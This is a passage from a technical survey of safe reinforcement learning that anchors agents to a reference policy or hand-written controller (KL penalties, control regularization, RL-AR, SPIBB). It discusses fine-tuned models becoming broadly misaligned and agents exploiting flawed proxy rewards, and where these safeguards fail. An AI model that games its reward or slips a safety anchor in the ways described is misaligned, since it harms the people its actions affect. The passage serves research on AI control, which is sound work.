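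The penalty did much less harm on more realistic tasks. The model learned to answer questions in Faroese, which rarely appears in fine-tuning data, slightly better with the penalty than without it (45% against 42%). In a reinforcement-learning test on school arithmetic, accuracy rose from 66% to 88% with the penalty and to 91% without it. The penalty apparently does little to hinder learning new knowledge, but it can make a task impossible to learn if the task contradicts what the reference confidently does. A customer with such a task would find the service useless and might not know why.

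Kaczér and colleagues got better overall results with a more selective method. They mixed in ordinary, helpful conversations equal to 5% of the customer's data, choosing those to which the original model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did. General misconduct fell to between 0.3% and 1.5%, lower than with the KL penalty in all four fields, and the model still learned the swapped symbols. However, 11% to 15% of its answers were incoherent, more than with the penalty. This method also depends on a trustworthy checkpoint, but uses it to help select the training data instead of restraining the model directly.

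All the tests of misconduct used supervised fine-tuning. The only reinforcement-learning test measured arithmetic, so it doesn't show whether the penalty would stop misconduct that a flawed reward encourages. The protection may not last either. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues in which a model trained with the penalty became broadly misaligned after a small amount of further training without it.

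## Scripted controllers as the reference

Anyone who knows the engineer's rule for a scripted controller can work out what it will do in a given situation without running it. For some scripted controllers, engineers can also prove that the machine stays within certain limits. Developers of a checkpoint depend on tests because nobody can work out its behaviour from its network weights.

### What reading the rule can establish

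*Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Verma and colleagues, 2019) uses a short rule to drive the fourth car in a line of five. The rule multiplies the gap ahead minus the gap behind by 0.4, then adds 0.5 times the rate at which that difference is growing. The car accelerates by a fixed amount if the total is positive and brakes twice as hard if it is negative.

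The formula in their appendix subtracts the position of the car behind instead of adding it, so a car that followed the formula literally would brake almost all the time. This is presumably a misprint and not what they ran. But a reader can find the error in a minute by working through the formula by hand, and nobody can find a comparable mistake in a neural network that way.

A proof about a controller starts from equations that describe the system, such as how a pole topples or how insulin lowers blood sugar, and it holds only as far as those equations are accurate. Many engineers skip the proof. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2021) assumes that hand-written robot controllers are safe because they are explicitly derived and deterministic. Many such controllers probably are safe, but neither property makes them so, and a deterministic controller with a mistake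 in it will repeat that mistake every time.

### One action per state

A deterministic controller picks one action in each state and gives every other action zero probability. An agent that ever does anything else has an infinite KL divergence from it, and a quantilizer can only copy it. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee also excludes agents that take actions the reference never takes.

Designers usually avoid this by adding noise, treating the controller's output as the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The divergence is then finite and depends heavily on $\sigma$, as with Rudner and colleagues' imitators. If the agent's distribution is equally wide and its mean differs from the controller's output by 0.5, the divergence is 12.5 nats per step with $\sigma=0.1$ but only 0.5 nats with $\sigma=0.5$.

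The designer has to choose $\sigma$ because the controller doesn't supply it, and the choice determines which actions count as rare. The noisy reference lands more than 0.5 away from the scripted action about once in 1.7 million steps with $\sigma=0.1$, but in 32% of steps with $\sigma=0.5$.

The width of the noise also changes the effective strength of the penalty. Suppose the proxy reward rises by $g$ for each unit that the action moves in some direction. The KL-regularized solution multiplies the normal distribution by $\exp(ga/\beta)$ and renormalizes, which shifts the mean by $g\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves the width unchanged. With $g=5$ and $\beta=1$, the agent moves 0.05 from the script when $\sigma=0.1$ and 1.25 when $\sigma=0.5$. Making the noise five times wider to keep the numbers manageable therefore in effect cuts the penalty by a factor of 25.

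This kind of noise carries no information about danger, so steering half a unit toward a ditch incurs the same penalty as steering half a unit away from it. The penalty also discourages precision, because an agent that follows the script exactly, but with a tenth of the noise, is penalized 1.8 nats per step. Changing the shape of the noise doesn't help much. Rudner and colleagues tried the Laplace distribution, which gives large deviations more probability than the normal distribution does, and training still had the same problem, though less severely.

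When the actions are separate options, designers can score each one instead of adding noise around a single choice. *SHORE* (2026), a method for packing boxes into bins, multiplies the learned policy's weight for each placement by an estimate of the placement's stability, raised to a power $w$ between 0 and 1. If the estimate is 1 for one placement and 0.01 for another, the second placement's probability relative to the first falls by a factor of 100 at $w=1$ and a factor of 10 at $w=0.5$. The agent still occasionally tries placements with low estimates, so it can learn when an estimate is wrong. Some of those placements will really be unstable, and trying them is less acceptable when the agent is treating patients than when it is packing boxes.

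### Blending the learned and scripted actions

Cheng and colleagues avoid the infinite divergence by averaging actions. At each step the machine carries out

$$u=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,u_{\mathrm{learned}}+\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,u_{\mathrm{script}}.$$

The executed action is a weighted average of the learned and scripted actions, and with $\lambda=4$ the script contributes 80% of it. The method is called control regularization because this average is the action that minimizes the squared distance to the learned action plus $\lambda$ times the squared distance to the scripted one.

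The blend caps the deviation, unlike a KL penalty. In their version of CartPole, a simulation in which a cart balances a pole, the force on the cart lies between −10 and 10. With $\lambda=4$, the blended force stays within 4 of the script's, however much reward a larger deviation would earn.

Averaging the scripted and learned actions can also be dangerous. If an obstacle is straight ahead and the script steers left while the learned policy steers right, the averaged action steers into it.

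A cap on each action doesn't stop small deviations from adding up, as they did with Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin doses. Cheng and colleagues deal with this by using a script from $\mathcal H^\infty$ control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers to withstand the worst disturbance of a given size. They treat the learned policy as one more disturbance. Their Theorem 2 concludes that the system's state $s$, measured from its target, ends up within the distance

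$$\lVert s\rVert\le\frac{1}{\sigma_m}\left(2\lVert P\rVert\,C_D+\frac{2}{1+\lambda}\lVert PB_2\rVert\,C_\pi\right).$$

Here $C_D$ is the largest error in the engineer's model, $C_\pi$ is the largest difference between the learned and scripted actions, and $\sigma_m$ is larger for a more robust script. The matrix $P$ comes from the controller's design, and $B_2$ describes how actions affect the system. Suppose model error contributes 1 to this distance and the learned policy contributes 5 when the script has no weight ($\lambda=0$). The limit is then 6 at $\lambda=0$, 2 at $\lambda=4$ and 1.5 at $\lambda=9$. It never drops below 1, because giving the script more weight doesn't reduce the error in the engineer's model.

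This theorem is useful when the reward may be flawed, because it doesn't depend on the reward. It holds for any learned policy with bounded actions, including one that exploits the proxy.

The theorem also has limitations. To know $C_D$, the engineer has to know how wrong the model can be, which is hard without knowing the true system. The proof also establishes slightly less than the theorem states. It shows that $s^{\top}Ps$ falls whenever the state is outside the theorem's bound, which confines the state to an ellipsoid around the region within that bound, not to the region itself. Finally, stability only means that the state stays near its target, so a stable car can still crash if the allowed distance from the target is larger than the gap to the car in front.

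In CartPole, Cheng and colleagues built the script from a model whose masses and lengths were off by about 60%. The largest deviation from the upright position shrank as $\lambda$ grew, as the theorem predicts. They also ran tests on the line of cars, using data from real drivers on eight miles of public road, and in a racing simulator. In both, the scripts were simple hand-written rules to which the proof doesn't apply.

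On all three tasks, agents with a well-chosen blend earned more reward than either the script or the same learning algorithm alone. The best $\lambda$ was around 4 for CartPole and 5 for the cars. With less weight on the script, results varied widely between runs, and with more, the agent had too little freedom to improve. Training directly on the penalty that is supposed to be equivalent to the blend gave lower rewards and more variation. The results don't include crash rates.

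### Letting the weight depend on the state

With a fixed $\lambda$, the agent never fully loses the script's faults. If the learned action is ideal and the script's is off by 0.5, a blend with $\lambda=4$ is off by 0.4. Cheng and colleagues therefore also tried a version that relies more on the script when the agent has just predicted its reward badly, which gave the best results in the racing simulator.

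Rana and colleagues give the script and the learned policy each a normal distribution over actions, then blend the two so that the narrower one dominates. They argue that a KL penalty alone offers little safety during training because the agent still chooses every action, whereas a blend lets the script influence actions from the first step. Their method depends on the learned policy being uncertain in unfamiliar states. Rudner and colleagues found that networks fitted to demonstrations are often overconfident in such states, which would cause the learned policy to override the script there.

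Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, train a network to choose the weight. Their script is a model predictive controller. At every step it uses an estimated model of the system to plan several steps ahead, rules out plans that break a safety limit, carries out the first action of the best remaining plan, and then plans again. The combined action is

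$$a=\beta(s)\,a_{\mathrm{script}}+\big(1-\beta(s)\big)\,a_{\mathrm{learned}},$$

where $\beta(s)$ is now a weight between 0 and 1 and not the strength of a penalty. It starts close to 1 everywhere. Training then adjusts it in each state toward whatever value gives the highest predicted reward.

The RL-AR method was tested on four simulated tasks. Two involve controlling a diabetic patient's blood sugar, one with insulin alone and one with insulin and glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. The other two involve controlling a chemical reactor and balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole). The table shows how many of the first 100 training episodes ended in failure, averaged over five runs.

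| Method | Insulin | Insulin and glucagon | Reactor | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Script alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Script plus a learned correction | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| SAC (ignores safety) | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |
| CPO (learns safety limits) | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100.0 | 21.8 |
| SEditor (edits unsafe actions) | 6.8 | 74.6 | 97.2 | 17.4 |

In this comparison, the last three methods had no model of the system. When Tian and colleagues first trained them on the estimated model, they failed less often, but only SEditor on the insulin task avoided failure completely. After training, RL-AR earned clearly more reward than the script on every task. It roughly matched SAC on CartPole and beat it on the other three.

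These are good results for learning without accidents. Five runs of 100 episodes without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.6% per episode with 95% confidence, if the episodes are alike. The accompanying theorem adds little. It limits the difference in long-run reward between the blend and the script, but the limit grows with the number of states. Suppose there are 1,000 states, rewards are between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the theorem's constants for how quickly rewards and transitions change with the action are 1. If the two actions differ by one unit and $\beta=0.999$, the theorem allows a difference of 10,000 in long-run reward, although no two policies could differ by more than 200.

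RL-AR has a more basic problem for a designer who distrusts the reward, because the reward determines how much weight the script gets. Tian and colleagues prove that if the learned policy converges to the one that earns the most reward, the weight on the script falls to zero. They count this as an advantage, since the script no longer limits the agent. But if the reward favoured a harmful policy, the script would lose its influence in the same way. Their experiments don't test this, because the script and the agent optimised the same reward, which already included heavy penalties for dangerous outcomes.

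### When the model behind the script is wrong

Tian and colleagues also varied the simulated patient on the insulin task until the method failed. Failures began when insulin left the blood and its effect on blood sugar faded, both at three-eighths or less of the rates the script's model assumed. At three-eighths, with everything else as in the model, each dose would have about seven times its expected total effect.

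The script caused all of these failures. As the agent learned from the real patient, it began to correct the script's doses and the failures stopped. A strong, permanent penalty for deviating from the script would have prevented that correction.

The patient in the main experiment was past one of the two thresholds. Insulin's effect faded at 35% of the assumed rate, although insulin left the blood at 71% of the rate assumed for that. The zeros in the table therefore show that the script tolerates some large errors, but an engineer who knows only that a model is "about 60% off" can't tell whether a script is safe, because that depends on which numbers are wrong and whether their errors compound.

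### Keeping the baseline where data are thin

Another approach uses the script only where the designers lack evidence. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces SPIBB, a method that counts how often each action occurs in each state in a fixed set of recordings of an existing policy, the baseline. If the count is below a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the baseline does. The remaining probability in that state goes to the action estimated to be best among those that meet the threshold. Falling back on the baseline serves the same purpose as the imitator's requests for help from its demonstrator.

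Suppose a driver parks on the on-ramp once in 1,000 passes, and the threshold is 10. After 1,000 recorded passes, the data contain about one parked car, so the new policy must park exactly 0.1% of the time, however high the proxy reward for parking. This rule is stricter than any divergence limit discussed so far. After 100,000 passes, the data contain about 100 parked cars and the restriction disappears. If the reward is average speed, the new policy may now park every time. More data fixes the uncertainty about outcomes that SPIBB protects against, but it doesn't fix a reward that scores a known outcome wrongly.

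The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's expected reward falls short of the baseline's by at most

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\text{estimated improvement},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. One of their tests is a grid of 25 squares with four actions, where $\gamma=0.95$ and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. With $N_\wedge=20$ and $\delta=0.05$, the first term is about 128, so the guarantee is empty. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million.

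In practice, far smaller thresholds worked. Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid experiment 100,000 times with fresh data and examined the worst 1% of results. Ordinary learning from recordings often produced disastrous policies there, because an action seen only once or twice had happened to turn out well. SPIBB with a threshold of 20 still outperformed the baseline. They also tested a simulated helicopter task, using a neural network instead of a table of states and estimated counts instead of exact ones. Ordinary learning did worse than the baseline on average, while SPIBB with a threshold of at least 8 beat the baseline even when averaged over its worst tenth of runs.

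Later work has made the gap between proof and practice clearer. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the sharp threshold with a gradual one and called the result provably safe. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that this claim doesn't hold. They repaired the algorithms, but found that the new guarantees need huge amounts of data to be useful and that a version with no guarantee performed best. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) tries to reduce the amount of data needed, but *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the data requirements of such guarantees as substantial.

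SPIBB cannot change a deterministic script using only recordings of it. The recordings contain no other actions, so every alternative has a count of zero, and the new policy must give each one the script's probability, which is also zero. The baselines in these experiments were all random to some degree. To use SPIBB with a script, somebody has to run the script with noise in the real system. If the noise replaces 1% of its actions with one of three alternatives, collecting 20 examples of each takes about 6,000 visits to every state, and any harm from the noise happens during those visits.

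*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends this kind of guarantee to agents that keep learning as they act, and its method matches or beats standard algorithms on 57 Atari games. But the method keeps each update close to the current policy, so the anchor moves with the agent, as in a reference reset, and the agent can drift away from the original script.

### Enforcing rules without an anchor

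If designers can write down what must not happen, they may not need to keep the agent close to a reference policy. In *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL*, Cai, Zhang and Wang (2026) let a learner explore freely while a separate program, the guardian, replaces any action that breaks the rules with one that obeys them. On a standard set of Atari games with limited practice, the method scored 45% higher than earlier methods that combine recorded and new experience. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) builds stability into the network's architecture, so that training can't produce an unstable controller. It leaves the use of existing controllers to future work.

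Unlike a penalty, an enforced rule is guaranteed to hold whatever the reward favours. But it doesn't protect against harms that nobody wrote down, while a good reference discourages those too. Games also have simpler rules than most settings where people would want this kind of safeguard.

### Situations and tasks without a rule

Scripts also leave things out. The car-following rule uses only the positions and speeds of two other cars. If a child runs into the road, it returns the same acceleration as it would on a clear road. The added noise is no wider there, so a penalty keeps the agent as close to this acceleration as to any other. An engineer could widen the noise outside the conditions the controller was built for, but would first have to list those conditions. Rana and colleagues note that the modelling and tuning become impractical as robots move into everyday, unstructured surroundings.

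The problem is more severe for open-ended language. An engineer can script a telephone booking system because the program has few possible moves, and Laroche and colleagues mention such hand-designed dialogue systems as natural baselines. Even there, the rule may not be available. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) lists dialogue among the applications where people supervise the data collection and nobody knows the baseline's probabilities. Simão and colleagues estimate the baseline from the data instead, with little loss of performance in their tests, but the reference is then a learned imitator rather than a readable rule.

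No comparable list of moves exists for a general chatbot. A script that always refuses is easy to write, but it is nearly useless as a safe, weak reference. Adding noise doesn't help, because a word can't be adjusted slightly, as a steering angle can, and two words can't be averaged. Suppose a designer spreads 1% of the probability at each step evenly over 100,000 other tokens. Each departure from the script then incurs a penalty of about 16 nats, so a 20-token sentence incurs over 300, whether it is useful or harmful.
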